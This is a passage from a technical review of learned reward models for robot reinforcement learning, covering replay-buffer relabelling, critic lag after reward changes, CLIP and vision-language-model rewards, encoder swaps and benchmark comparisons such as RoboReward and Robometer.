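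The size of the error matters too. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) deliberately put inaccurate rewards into the buffer by recording 50,000 steps of random behaviour and giving every step the lowest possible reward. This significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 comparisons on simulated robots and never significantly harmed it. Random behaviour deserves a reward close to the minimum anyway, so the bias was small. A reward of 1 for a near-miss is a much larger error, and it favours the wrong behaviour. The experiments don't show how long inaccurate rewards can safely stay in the buffer, because an algorithm such as PEBBLE would replace them at its first update.

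Copying old experience can multiply reward errors. *RoHIL* (2026) uses an image-generating model to show each recording from one workstation under four other lighting conditions, keeping the actions, rewards and end-of-rollout markers the same. EvoHIL does something similar in a later training phase that doesn't use the robot. Changing the lighting in an image doesn't move the object, so a correct reward stays correct, but if the classifier got the original reward wrong, RoHIL's buffer contains the error five times.

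Relabelling also has to update the end-of-rollout marks. Suppose the old classifier mistook a near-miss for a success and ended the rollout there. If the program changes the reward to 0 but leaves the mark in place, the critic is trained towards a value of 0 for that step, although one more push might finish the task. Removing the mark changes the target to γQ(s′, a′), the discounted value of continuing. If the new classifier detects a success in the middle of an old rollout, the program has to end the rollout there, or the critic may count later rewards that the robot could no longer have earned.

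### What relabelling costs

PEBBLE rescores the whole buffer at once. The imitation method in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) instead computes each reward only when training draws that step from the buffer, as Singh and colleagues' program did.

Rescoring a buffer of 100,000 steps takes as many reward calculations as scoring about 390 batches of 256 steps. If the reward model changes more often than once every 390 batches, computing rewards on demand takes fewer calculations than rescoring the whole buffer after each change and saving the results, because the program never scores steps that training doesn't use. With less frequent changes, rescoring the whole buffer takes fewer.

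A small classifier that takes a millisecond per frame could rescore those 100,000 steps in under two minutes. A vision-language model that takes half a second per frame would need almost 14 hours, and would have to start again after the next update. Engineers could shorten this by rescoring only the frames that earned a reward of 1. If the buffer contains 1,000 rollouts and each ends at its first reward, there are at most 1,000 such frames, and the slow model could check them in a little over eight minutes. This would catch false successes but not successes that the old version missed. It is probably a good compromise when computing time is short, since false successes tend to do more damage than missed ones.

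### Why the critic lags behind the new rewards

After relabelling, the critic's weights still reflect the old rewards. If an action led directly to a false success and ended the rollout, relabelling corrects its training target at once. The action before it already had a reward of 0. Its target was too high only because it included the critic's estimate for the next action, and it stays too high until the critic has lowered that estimate. The correction therefore spreads backward from the end of the rollout, as the error did.

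Many systems slow this down further by taking the estimate in the target from a slowly changing copy of the critic. EvoHIL's copy moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current critic at each update. Even if the critic always fitted its targets perfectly, the excess value one decision before the false success would take about 140 updates to halve, and the excess ten decisions before it would take about 1,900. The policy learns from these estimates, so the robot may keep attempting the near-miss for some time after every stored reward is correct.

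Blondé and colleagues describe the critic's target as having two moving parts, since the critic's own estimates change and so does the learned reward. Errors in the reward also make the critic's estimates more variable, especially when distant rewards count for a lot. Their main remedy is a penalty during reward training,

λ(‖∇D‖ − k)²,

where D is the classifier's output, ‖∇D‖ measures how steeply it changes with the input, k is the desired steepness and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their imitation experiments on simulated robots, leaving the reward unconstrained gave the worst results of all the options they compared. The penalty doesn't stop the reward from changing over time, but it makes it harder for a tiny difference between two situations to produce a large difference in reward.

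Engineers sometimes want the critic to change slowly. In its later phase of training on relit recordings, EvoHIL penalises the critic for moving away from its old estimates on demonstrations and human corrections. Zhang and colleagues tested a related penalty, applied to the networks' internal features and chosen actions, with a simpler policy that plugged in a USB connector. With the penalty, success was 100 per cent in both the original and the new light. Without it, success was 77 per cent in the original light and 67 per cent in the new, again in single runs. Such a penalty makes sense if only the light has changed and the old estimates were good, but it would also help to preserve any old estimate that rested on a false reward.

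### Measuring and slowing the change in reward

A simple way to see how much a reward changes during training is to score the same stored steps with every version. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, did this for a method called REED, which also trains the reward model's internal representation to predict what happens next. If K versions give a stored step the rewards r₁ to r_K, with average r̄, the step's variance is

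V = [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / K.

A low variance means the updates have hardly changed the reward for that step. On two simulated walking tasks, REED's rewards were more stable than ordinary PEBBLE's when the teacher had made few comparisons. With 500 or more comparisons, there was little difference.

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that this stability partly explains why REED's policies were better. With 50 comparisons on a two-legged walking task, REED's policies earned 66 per cent as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward, and PEBBLE's earned 21 per cent. But on the four-legged task with 500 comparisons, the figures were 110 and 56 per cent even though the two methods had similar stability, so something else must account for much of that gap.

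The average variance can also hide the changes that matter most. If an update lowers the reward from 1 to 0 on 100 near-misses and leaves the other 99,900 steps unchanged, the variance is 0.25 for each near-miss but only 0.00025 on average. The steps whose rewards changed most are therefore worth looking at. Low variance is not evidence of accuracy, since a reward model that always gave every step the same score would have a variance of zero.

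Engineers can also make the reward change more slowly. In *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Weng and Tan (2023) keep an older copy of the reward network, called a target reward network, and update it at regular intervals. The policy receives a weighted sum of the rewards from the current network and the copy. They also make the reward network learn at least as fast as the critic, and the critic at least as fast as the policy, to give each a better chance of keeping up with the changes it depends on.

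When Qian and colleagues removed the target network in a driving simulator, performance fell and became more variable. Their policies learned from fresh experience, so this is evidence about sudden changes in reward rather than old rewards in a buffer. Their method also averages the two networks' outputs, which is more predictable than averaging network weights, as EvoHIL does. If both outputs count equally, a near-miss that earned 1 from the old network and 0 from the new one would earn 0.5.

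Changing the classifier slowly is a drawback when the update corrects an exploit, because the policy continues to receive rewards for exploiting the old error during the transition. In EvoHIL, those rewards stay in the buffer for as long as the experience does. Once engineers know which error a policy is exploiting and have checked that the new version removes it, it is probably better to switch at once, relabel the affected experience, and train the critic for a while before the robot resumes practice.

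## Image-text similarity as reward, and the choice of encoder

The success classifiers described so far all needed images of the specific task. A model trained on captioned pictures can score how well a camera frame matches a sentence, so describing a new task takes seconds. But engineers usually use a model that someone else trained, and when they want a better one, they replace the entire encoder.

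### How CLIP scores a camera frame

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both output lists of numbers of the same length. It learned from images paired with captions. Let c_ij be the similarity between image i and caption j in a training batch. As *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) sets out, training reduces

−log [exp(c_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(c_ij/τ)]

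for every image, and a matching quantity for every caption. The loss is small when an image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The temperature τ sets how much a given difference in similarity counts.

Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If s is the embedding of the camera frame and g the embedding of the task description, both scaled to length 1, the reward is

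r = s·g.

Nobody has to train a reward head, because the text embedding g serves as the head's weights.

### One humanoid and four encoders

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) used this reward to train a simulated humanoid robot from sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers watched 100 rollouts for each task and counted a rollout as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of rollouts, and never succeeded at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make it impossible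 to balance on one leg.

With the same sentence, the robot's success depended heavily on how the scene looked. It knelt in 36 per cent of rollouts with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic textures raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle raised it to 100 per cent.

A refinement called goal-baseline regularization uses a second sentence, such as "a humanoid robot", to describe the scene without the goal. Let b be its embedding and L the line through b and g. The reward becomes

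r = 1 − ½‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where proj_L(s) is the point on L closest to s. With α = 0, this is the plain cosine again, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2s·g for vectors of length 1. With α = 1, only the position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts, and differences between images at right angles to it have no effect. Intermediate values usually agreed best with human labels, and the refinement helped small models more than large ones. It didn't rescue the three tasks on which the robot fell short.

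For the kneeling task, Rocamonde and colleagues also kept the sentence fixed and trained policies with four versions of CLIP, in effect swapping the encoder.

| Encoder, from smallest to largest | Kneeling success |
|---|---|
| RN50 | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 100% |

The EPIC distance between each model's rewards and human labels of the same images gave no warning of this jump, because it fell smoothly as the models grew. For a task where every pose is either right or wrong, the correlation behind that distance is

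ρ = (σ_label / σ_CLIP) × (m_goal − m_other),

where m_goal and m_other are the average CLIP scores of right and wrong poses and the σs are the standard deviations of the labels and scores. But a policy looks for the highest score it can reach, whatever the averages. Suppose kneeling scores 0.30 and other poses average 0.25, but one odd crouch scores 0.31 with the smaller model and 0.29 with the larger. The averages hardly differ between the models, yet the best policy changes from crouching to kneeling. This is probably at least part of the explanation.

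The test images may also have made the small models look better than they were. Rocamonde and colleagues collected the images from a training run with the largest model, so they may have missed poses that only a smaller model would score too highly. The same weakness appeared with the Mirage reward.

The encoders differed in training data as well as size, because RN50 came from OpenAI and the other three came from a later project. *VIP* (2022) makes a cleaner comparison between two encoders, VIP and R3M, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same first-person videos but with different objectives. The reward came from the distance between the embeddings of the camera frame and a picture of the goal. A real robot arm learned each task from about 20 demonstrations, either by plain imitation or by giving more weight to steps with higher reward. The table gives success rates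 over ten trials.

| Task | VIP, imitation | VIP, with reward | R3M, imitation | R3M, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Push bottle | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Place melon | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold towel | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The policies also used the encoder's embeddings as input, so changing the encoder changed both the reward and the policies' input. The imitation columns help separate the two effects. VIP's reward improved performance on all four tasks, while R3M's improved it only on the easier two. On the harder two, R3M's policies failed even without the reward, so its embeddings may have been the problem.

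In a simulated kitchen, a planner chose actions by trying many sequences and keeping those with high reward. When the planner tried more sequences, its success rate rose to 44 per cent with VIP but often fell with the other encoders tested. An encoder may therefore seem adequate with a weak optimiser and fail with a stronger one.

The scores from 2022 and 2023 are now outdated, and CLIP rewards mostly serve as a baseline or a low-compute source of guidance. *Preference VLM* (2025) says they are often too coarse for fine manipulation. *Reward-Zero* (2026) still uses a small CLIP model for shaping, partly because it scores a frame in about 5 milliseconds, compared with 2 seconds for a model that first writes a caption. *MVR* (2026) runs Rocamonde and colleagues' method with ViT-H-14 for comparison. The humanoid never learned to kneel with that type of encoder, so a weak result for the method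 could be due to the encoder.

### Similarity with a threshold

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned similarity into a yes-or-no reward. Their program compares the current frame with the goal and with a fixed set of other goals, and computes

p = exp(s·g/τ) / Σ exp(s·g′/τ),

where the sum covers all the goals g′, including g. The policy receives a reward of 1, and the rollout ends, when p exceeds a threshold β. Agents trained this way learned to find and lift objects in a virtual house and to open apps on a simulated phone. Enlarging the model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the rewards more accurate and increased the true reward that the agents earned. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, though the learned reward stayed somewhat higher than the true one.

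With this formula, p stays the same if a new encoder raises every similarity by the same amount, but it changes if the new encoder widens or narrows the gaps between similarities. Suppose there is only one other goal, τ is 0.05, and a finished frame has a similarity of 0.30 to the right goal and 0.25 to the other. Then p is 0.73, which passes a threshold of 0.7. If a new encoder ranks the goals in the same order but narrows the gap to 0.02, p falls to 0.60 and the robot gets no reward for finishing.

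A threshold on the cosine itself is more fragile. *ReCAST* (2026), a paper on image generation, notes that CLIP-style models place images and texts in separate regions, so their cosines fall within a narrow positive band. Even a slight shift in that band can leave an old threshold above or below every score.

### Why an old head can reward the near-miss

Suppose an encoder represents each scene as two numbers, with a finished task at (1, 0) and a near-miss at (0, 1). The reward head outputs the first number as the reward, so success earns 1 and the near-miss earns 0. After retraining, the encoder maps success to (0, 1) and the near-miss to (1, 0). It distinguishes the two outcomes as well as before, but the unchanged head now gives 0 for success and 1 for the near-miss. The EPIC distance between the old and new rewards is 1, the largest possible.

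Nothing in ordinary training prevents such a swap. CLIP's loss depends on the embeddings only through their cosines. If one applies the same rotation or reflection Q to every image and text embedding, then

(Qs)·(Qg) = s·g,

so the loss is exactly the same. Which direction comes to represent "finished" depends on accidents such as the random initial weights. An encoder fine-tuned from the old weights starts with the old directions and may stay near them, but the loss doesn't require this.

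Rocamonde and colleagues' comparison avoided the problem because they replaced both of CLIP's encoders together and encoded the sentence again, so the new text embedding matched the new image encoder. The problem arises when something computed with the old encoder remains in use. Their program computes the text embedding once, at the start of training, and stores already computed rewards in the replay buffer. If someone replaced the image encoder halfway through a run, the old text embedding and the old rewards would both remain.

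Stored goal embeddings break in the same way as a head. In Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, the goal g is the average embedding of the last frames of demonstration videos, and the reward is

r = −‖f(x) − g‖² / κ,

where f(x) is the embedding of the current frame and κ a scale based on the average distance between the demonstrations' first frames and the goal. In the two-number example, the stored goal is (1, 0). After the swap, the near-miss lands exactly on it and earns 0, the maximum, while success earns −2/κ. If engineers recompute g but forget κ, the best policy stays the same, but the size of the rewards may no longer suit the learning algorithm.

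Even a change in how the program prepares images can have this effect. In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding a robot for outcomes that resemble successful demonstrations in the embeddings of its own policy's visual encoder. They require the encoder's weights, the choice of layer, the image preprocessing and the method of combining patches to stay fixed. Training the whole policy would alter the encoder that supplies its reward, so they plan to train only a small correction to the policy's actions first, and to use a fixed copy of the encoder if they later train the rest. They have not yet tested the reward in training.

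### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to freeze the encoder, as Zakka and colleagues did. Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) give a related reason for doing so in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, where they warn that learning can become unstable if the encoder changes while the parts that depend on it are training. Those parts were a policy and a critic, not a reward function. However, freezing the encoder also preserves its blind spots. If Rocamonde and colleagues had kept to ViT-H-14, more training might never have taught their humanoid to kneel.

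Engineers who want a new encoder can refit everything that depends on it. With CLIP, encoding the task sentence again takes almost no compute. Recomputing goal embeddings requires the original photographs, so a laboratory that stored only the embeddings can't do it. Refitting a trained head or a threshold requires frames with trusted labels, including near-misses. The result is a new reward with its own errors, so someone has to test it.

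A third option is to translate the new embeddings into the old ones. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) does this for search databases. It runs both encoders on a sample of documents and trains a small function h to minimise the average of

‖h(f_new(x)) − f_old(x)‖².

*When the Bill Falls* (2026) reports that searches with such an adapter recovered 95 to 99 per cent of the results that re-encoding the whole database would have given, and that the translation took less than 10 microseconds per query. This is encouraging for search, but in a reward, an adapter with a small average error can still fail to separate successes from the rare near-misses that a policy could exploit. An old head also gains less from the new encoder the more closely the adapter imitates the old one.

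The last option is to train the new encoder so that the old head still works. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, developed this method for face recognition, where a company may have millions of stored embeddings and no wish to recompute them. They add a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = L(new head, new encoder) + λL(old head, new encoder).

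The old head is frozen, so the encoder has to produce embeddings that both heads can classify. This would penalise the swap in the two-number example, because the old head would misclassify every finished task.

Shen and colleagues trained an old model on half the people in a dataset and new models on all of them. They measured how many matching pairs of faces a system accepts when it wrongly accepts 1 non-matching pair in 10,000.

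| Embeddings compared | Matching pairs accepted |
|---|---|
| Old with old | 77.86% |
| New, trained independently, with old | 0.0% |
| New, kept numerically close to old, with old | 3.10% |
| New, trained for compatibility, with old | 80.25–80.59% |
| Compatible new with itself | 84.95–85.58% |
| Independent new with itself | 86.96% |

The independently trained model was the most accurate when its embeddings were compared with each other, but it was useless with the old embeddings. Making the new model compatible lowered its own accuracy by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Keeping the old embeddings sacrificed more accuracy, giving only 26 to 30 per cent of the improvement that re-encoding everything with the independent model would have brought. The method also failed when the new encoder could output only non-negative numbers and when the two models were trained with very different losses.

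The method could transfer to robots, with the old reward head in place of the face classifier, but this is an extrapolation. Shen and colleagues judge compatibility by average accuracy, so the classification of individual images can still change. The method also requires control over the new encoder's training, so a laboratory that downloads its encoder or rents it from a provider cannot use it.

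### A reward that hardly noticed the change

An encoder swap can also make very little difference. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-U1*, trained a model to restore damaged images and then answer questions about them. During reinforcement learning, one reward measured how closely the restored image matched the clean original in local brightness, contrast and structure. The other was semantic,

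r = exp(−α(1 − cosine)),

with the cosine taken between the embeddings of the restored and the clean image. Tang and colleagues repeated the training with four encoders. The final score was 0.7398 with the default, a compressed CLIP model with 39 million parameters. It was 0.7376 with a larger CLIP, 0.7382 with SigLIP, a similar image-text model from a different training method, and 0.7345 with a weak encoder of 9 million parameters. The largest drop was 0.72 per cent.

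Part of the reason is that the encoder had little influence to begin with. Removing the semantic reward lowered the score only to 0.7236, so the default encoder added 0.0162. The weak encoder lost 0.0053, which is small relative to the full score but about a third of that gain.

The design also avoids the failures described above. The same encoder processes both images, so a rotation of its embeddings cancels out, and there is no stored goal or threshold to become outdated. The best possible outcome is also the same for every encoder, since a perfectly restored image has the same embedding as the original and so gets a reward of 1. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same image and rescales their rewards by the group's average and spread. This removes any uniform shift, but the choice of encoder can still alter the balance between the two rewards.

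Even when rewards are rescaled within a group, the choice of encoder affects the result. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) used this rescaling while training a language model to write programs that draw a described scene. The reward was the similarity between the drawing and its caption, with no reference image. After equal amounts of training, a separate measure of how well the drawings matched their captions was 0.545 with a small CLIP encoder, 0.571 with a larger one, 0.596 with SigLIP's base model and 0.589 with its larger model. The encoder also affected style. In the examples shown, the model trained with CLIP tended to use plain red and blue, while the one trained with SigLIP used muted colours, though both palettes can suit the same caption.

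Tang and colleagues also tried a version of their semantic reward that compares the restored image with a caption instead of the clean original, but they did not vary its encoder. Doing so would have been a closer test of the rewards that Rocamonde and colleagues used. Robot designers can easily adopt one part of the more tolerant design by storing photographs of the goal and encoding them again whenever the encoder changes. But a robot's camera will never record exactly the same picture twice, so the encoder still determines whether a shadow on the table affects the reward more than a drawer left slightly open.

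## General-purpose vision-language models as robot reward models

CLIP compares one camera frame with one sentence. Larger vision-language models can take a whole video, a written task and a set of scoring rules, and answer in words. Engineers can use such a model to compute rewards without further training, or fine-tune it on robot videos first. They can also swap it for a newer model by changing a name in the code, but a model that is better at most things may give worse rewards for a particular robot.

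### From a written answer to a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. To score a rollout, a program sends the model a sample of frames, the task and an instruction such as "answer with a number from 1 to 5". The program can read the number from the model's reply, as *RoboReward* does, or use the probability of a particular word such as "yes". Engineers can also attach a small trained reward head to the model's internal features.

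The prompt, the choice of frames and the rule for reading the answer all affect the reward, so a fair test of new weights must keep all three fixed. Wu and colleagues did this for the progress reward in *Large Reward Models*. They gave the same prompts to Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, and their fine-tuned version of it. Each model estimated how far through a recording a frame came, from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning reduced the average error from 0.378 to 0.302, which is still nearly a third of the scale.

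### Making failures out of successes

A reward model has to learn to recognize failure, but most large collections of robot videos show people successfully controlling robots. *RoboReward* took up to 1,200 videos from each dataset in one such collection, Open X-Embodiment, and created examples of failure from them in two ways.

One way is to keep the video and change the task. If a robot has put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the same video counts as a partial success if the task was to put the pepper on a shelf, and as a complete failure if the task was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each video and plans tasks that the robot would have failed to different degrees. A small Qwen model writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. The other way is to keep the task and cut the video short.

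The score depends only on the final state:

- 1: no relevant change
- 2: a small but insufficient change
- 3: good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet
- 4: one minor requirement is unmet
- 5: everything is done

The researchers chose this scale after simulation experiments in which policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on ground-truth reward. Policies trained on a learned yes-or-no score did significantly worse.

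The training set also includes human-scored, real attempts by robot policies from the RoboArena project. The researchers fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on the full set of 45,072 examples. They froze the vision encoder, so the fine-tuned models still miss any visual details that the encoder fails to capture.

### Twenty-two models on one benchmark

The accompanying benchmark has 2,831 videos from 23 datasets, with tasks that don't appear in the training set. A person checked every score. A model's error on a dataset is the average of |r̂ − r|, where r̂ is the model's score and r is the correct one, and its overall error is the mean of its errors on the 23 datasets. If the five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

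| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last of 22) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

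GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates its ability. It helped create the artificial failures, and the researchers discarded examples whose scores it rejected. The people who checked the test set also saw its reasoning. On RoboArena, where people assigned the scores, it came fifth. The RoboReward models had a similar advantage because they were trained on examples made the same way.

Without the artificial failures, the 4B model's overall error across many robots rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Its error on RoboArena hardly changed (0.806 with them and 0.797 without), so comparing the two versions only on RoboArena would not have revealed the difference.

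The benchmark also weights overestimates and underestimates equally. A model that scores failures 2 points too high can have the same error as one that scores successes 2 points too low, although false successes usually do more damage in training.

### Newer models are sometimes worse

Gemini 3 Pro has a lower overall error than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did better on 12 datasets, worse on 10 and equally well on one. The table shows some of the larger differences and also includes DROID, which uses the same robot set-up as RoboArena.

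| Dataset | Robot arm | Videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro error | Gemini 3 Pro error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Bridge | WidowX | 100 | 1.170 | 0.750 |
| Berkeley RPT | Franka | 86 | 0.709 | 0.395 |
| Stanford HYDRA | Franka | 91 | 0.495 | 0.846 |
| KAIST Nonprehensile | Franka | 53 | 1.113 | 1.491 |
| DROID | Franka | 100 | 0.920 | 0.820 |
| RoboArena | Franka | 1,000 | 0.936 | 1.234 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 22 models on Berkeley RPT but 20th on KAIST's dataset, in which the robot moves objects without grasping them. Both datasets use a Franka arm, so the type of arm alone doesn't determine which model is better. Camera position and the kind of task probably matter too.

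The RoboArena result is the most worrying for anyone training a robot, because its videos show policies' own attempts, which a reward model has to score during training. Gemini 3 Pro's error on these videos was about a third higher than its predecessor's. The newer model did slightly better on DROID, whose videos come from successful demonstrations. With only 100 videos, that improvement could be chance, but the RoboArena difference is too large to be.

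OpenAI's models show the same unevenness. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a higher error than GPT-5, released that August, on 16 of the 23 datasets. Between the two models, the error fell from 1.048 to 0.506 on one dataset of picking up and inserting objects, but rose from 0.310 to 0.759 on another dataset, Austin Sirius. Larger models weren't always better either, as Qwen3-VL with 30 billion parameters had an error of 0.903, slightly worse than the 8-billion version.

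The published comparison includes no model released after December 2025, so it can't show which current model is best. Newer models may make far fewer errors overall, but these results give no reason to assume that every release is better for every robot.

### Training a robot on the scores

RoboReward also reports training a real WidowX arm with three sources of reward, starting from a policy learned from demonstrations. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robots, each gave a score from 1 to 5 at the end of a rollout. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, and the table gives success rates over 20 trials.

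| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate model produced the better policies. Accuracy also correlated with policy performance in simulation, at 0.83, although most of the reward models compared were the same network at different stages of training. On Berkeley Bridge, the benchmark dataset recorded with a WidowX arm, GPT-5 mini had the lowest error, 0.530 compared with 0.770 for RoboReward 8B. It might have been the better reward for this robot, but the researchers didn't train a policy with it.

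Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made errors that a person would notice immediately. It gave a 5 to a rollout in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but a 2 when the robot did open the drawer. It also gave a 5 when the robot was holding the monkey above the towel and had not clearly put it down, so a policy trained on that score would get no additional reward for releasing the monkey.

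When the researchers asked the model to describe these videos, it named the objects correctly but got the key moments wrong. Its first description included a firm grasp and a pull, but the video clearly shows neither. The second description stopped before the drawer opened, and the third had the monkey placed on the towel. The researchers suggest that, in the first case, the model filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. This is plausible, but the model wrote its descriptions separately from its scores, so the descriptions may not explain the scores. Google has since directed users to version 2, which may make different mistakes.

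### Robometer learns from comparisons

Many progress models are trained on successful recordings in which frame t of T is labeled t/T. These labels don't work for a failed attempt, in which progress may rise and fall. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore also trains on comparisons between two videos. For each pair, the model outputs the probability that the first video shows the task done better, and training raises the probability of the correct answer. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction, or a normal video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards. Every video is reduced to eight frames so that the model can't use length to choose the answer.

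Robometer scores a robot from one video, using one head that outputs progress from 0 to 1 and another that outputs a probability of success. A third head makes the comparisons, which are not used as the reward. They help the other two heads because all three share the same underlying network, a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters.

Liang and colleagues added the parts of this training one at a time and tested each version on robots and scenes outside the training data.

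| Training | Score rises during successful videos (correlation) | Attempts ranked correctly (Kendall's τ) | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It doubled, while the correlation in the first column barely changed. A model could get a high correlation by raising its score as time passes, whatever the robot does, so the correlation is a poor test of a new version.

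In a second experiment, choosing between models by correlation would mean picking a reward that barely distinguishes success from failure. On a dataset of robot failures, an ordinary Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on that data had a correlation of 0.727, compared with 0.652 for Robometer without fine-tuning. But Qwen3-VL's τ was 0.102, compared with Robometer's 0.436, and its average gap between success and failure was 0.008, compared with 0.141.

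On the ranking test, RoboReward 8B reached 0.47 and the 4B model 0.50, the reverse of their order on RoboReward's own benchmark. Part of Robometer's lead comes from its larger dataset, but it still reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. Ties count for nothing in τ, so RoboReward's five-point scale may also have held it back. (*A robot that learns to open the wrong drawer* compares the two as rewards for a real robot.)

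### Predicted reward without success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning to reward a simulated arm that had to place a nut on a peg. After every step, the model judged whether the task was finished. The policy collected more predicted reward as training went on, but it never completed the task.

The model's error rates on clips from successful demonstrations help to explain this. It accepted 5.3 per cent of the clips in which the task was unfinished and only 0.6 per cent of those in which it was finished. In the earlier formula for the gap between the average rewards for success and failure, this gives

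J = 1 − 0.053 − 0.994 = −0.047.

The gap is negative, so on these clips an unfinished task earned more on average than a finished one.

Gumbsch and colleagues propose a method called Demo2Reward, which leaves the model alone and rewrites its instruction. They take a few demonstrations, three for each simulated task, and cut each into clips that end at different frames, labelled finished or unfinished. A second vision-language model examines some of the misjudged clips and suggests a new instruction. The program keeps the suggestion if it raises

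(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

Each search makes 100 attempts, and the program chooses the best instruction from ten searches.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put can in container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put nut on peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Put square nut on square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

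With a weight of 0.01, the search favors instructions that remove a few false successes even if they also remove many true ones. An instruction that made the model reject everything would score 1, and the winning instruction for the square nut scores only 1.0007. Even so, policies trained with the new instructions generally did better than those trained with the originals. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction led to about the same success rate as a ground-truth reward.

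The zero in every row applies only to the clips used to choose the instruction. Those clips all come from successful demonstrations, so they show unfinished tasks but no failed ones. A policy can still fail in a way that none of them shows.

### Why prompts and thresholds need resetting

An optimised instruction can depend on one model's mistakes. In a task where the robot pulls a box with a blue stick, the winning instruction refers to a "red stick", apparently because Qwen3-VL perceived the stick as red. A newer model that recognises the stick as blue might reject every success. Gumbsch and colleagues didn't try their rewritten instructions on another model, so the size of this effect is unknown. They did try a larger Qwen3-VL with the original instructions on two tasks, and the resulting policies were no better, and sometimes worse.

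A threshold also depends on the model. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy partly on rollouts generated by a world model. They used a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to select the successful rollouts for the policy to imitate. When they asked it for a plain yes or no on 40 rollouts they had labelled by hand, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so more than a third of the rollouts it accepted were failures.

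Guo and colleagues accepted a rollout only if the reward model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. A stricter rule can't recover missed successes and may miss more, but this matters less when a world model can easily generate hundreds of new rollouts. They fine-tuned the reward model only in the first of their two rounds, so they didn't have to apply the threshold to a new version.

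Suppose a model gives a near-miss odds of 3 to 1 for "yes" and a real success odds of 9 to 1. The probabilities are 0.75 and 0.90, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. Now suppose a new version ranks every rollout in the same order but is more confident, so that all the odds are squared. The near-miss rises to 9 to 1, or 0.90, and earns a reward. Engineers would have to raise the threshold to 0.94 to reproduce the old decisions. If the new version were instead less confident, so that all the odds were replaced by their square roots, the real success would fall to 0.75 and earn nothing until engineers lowered the threshold to 0.67.

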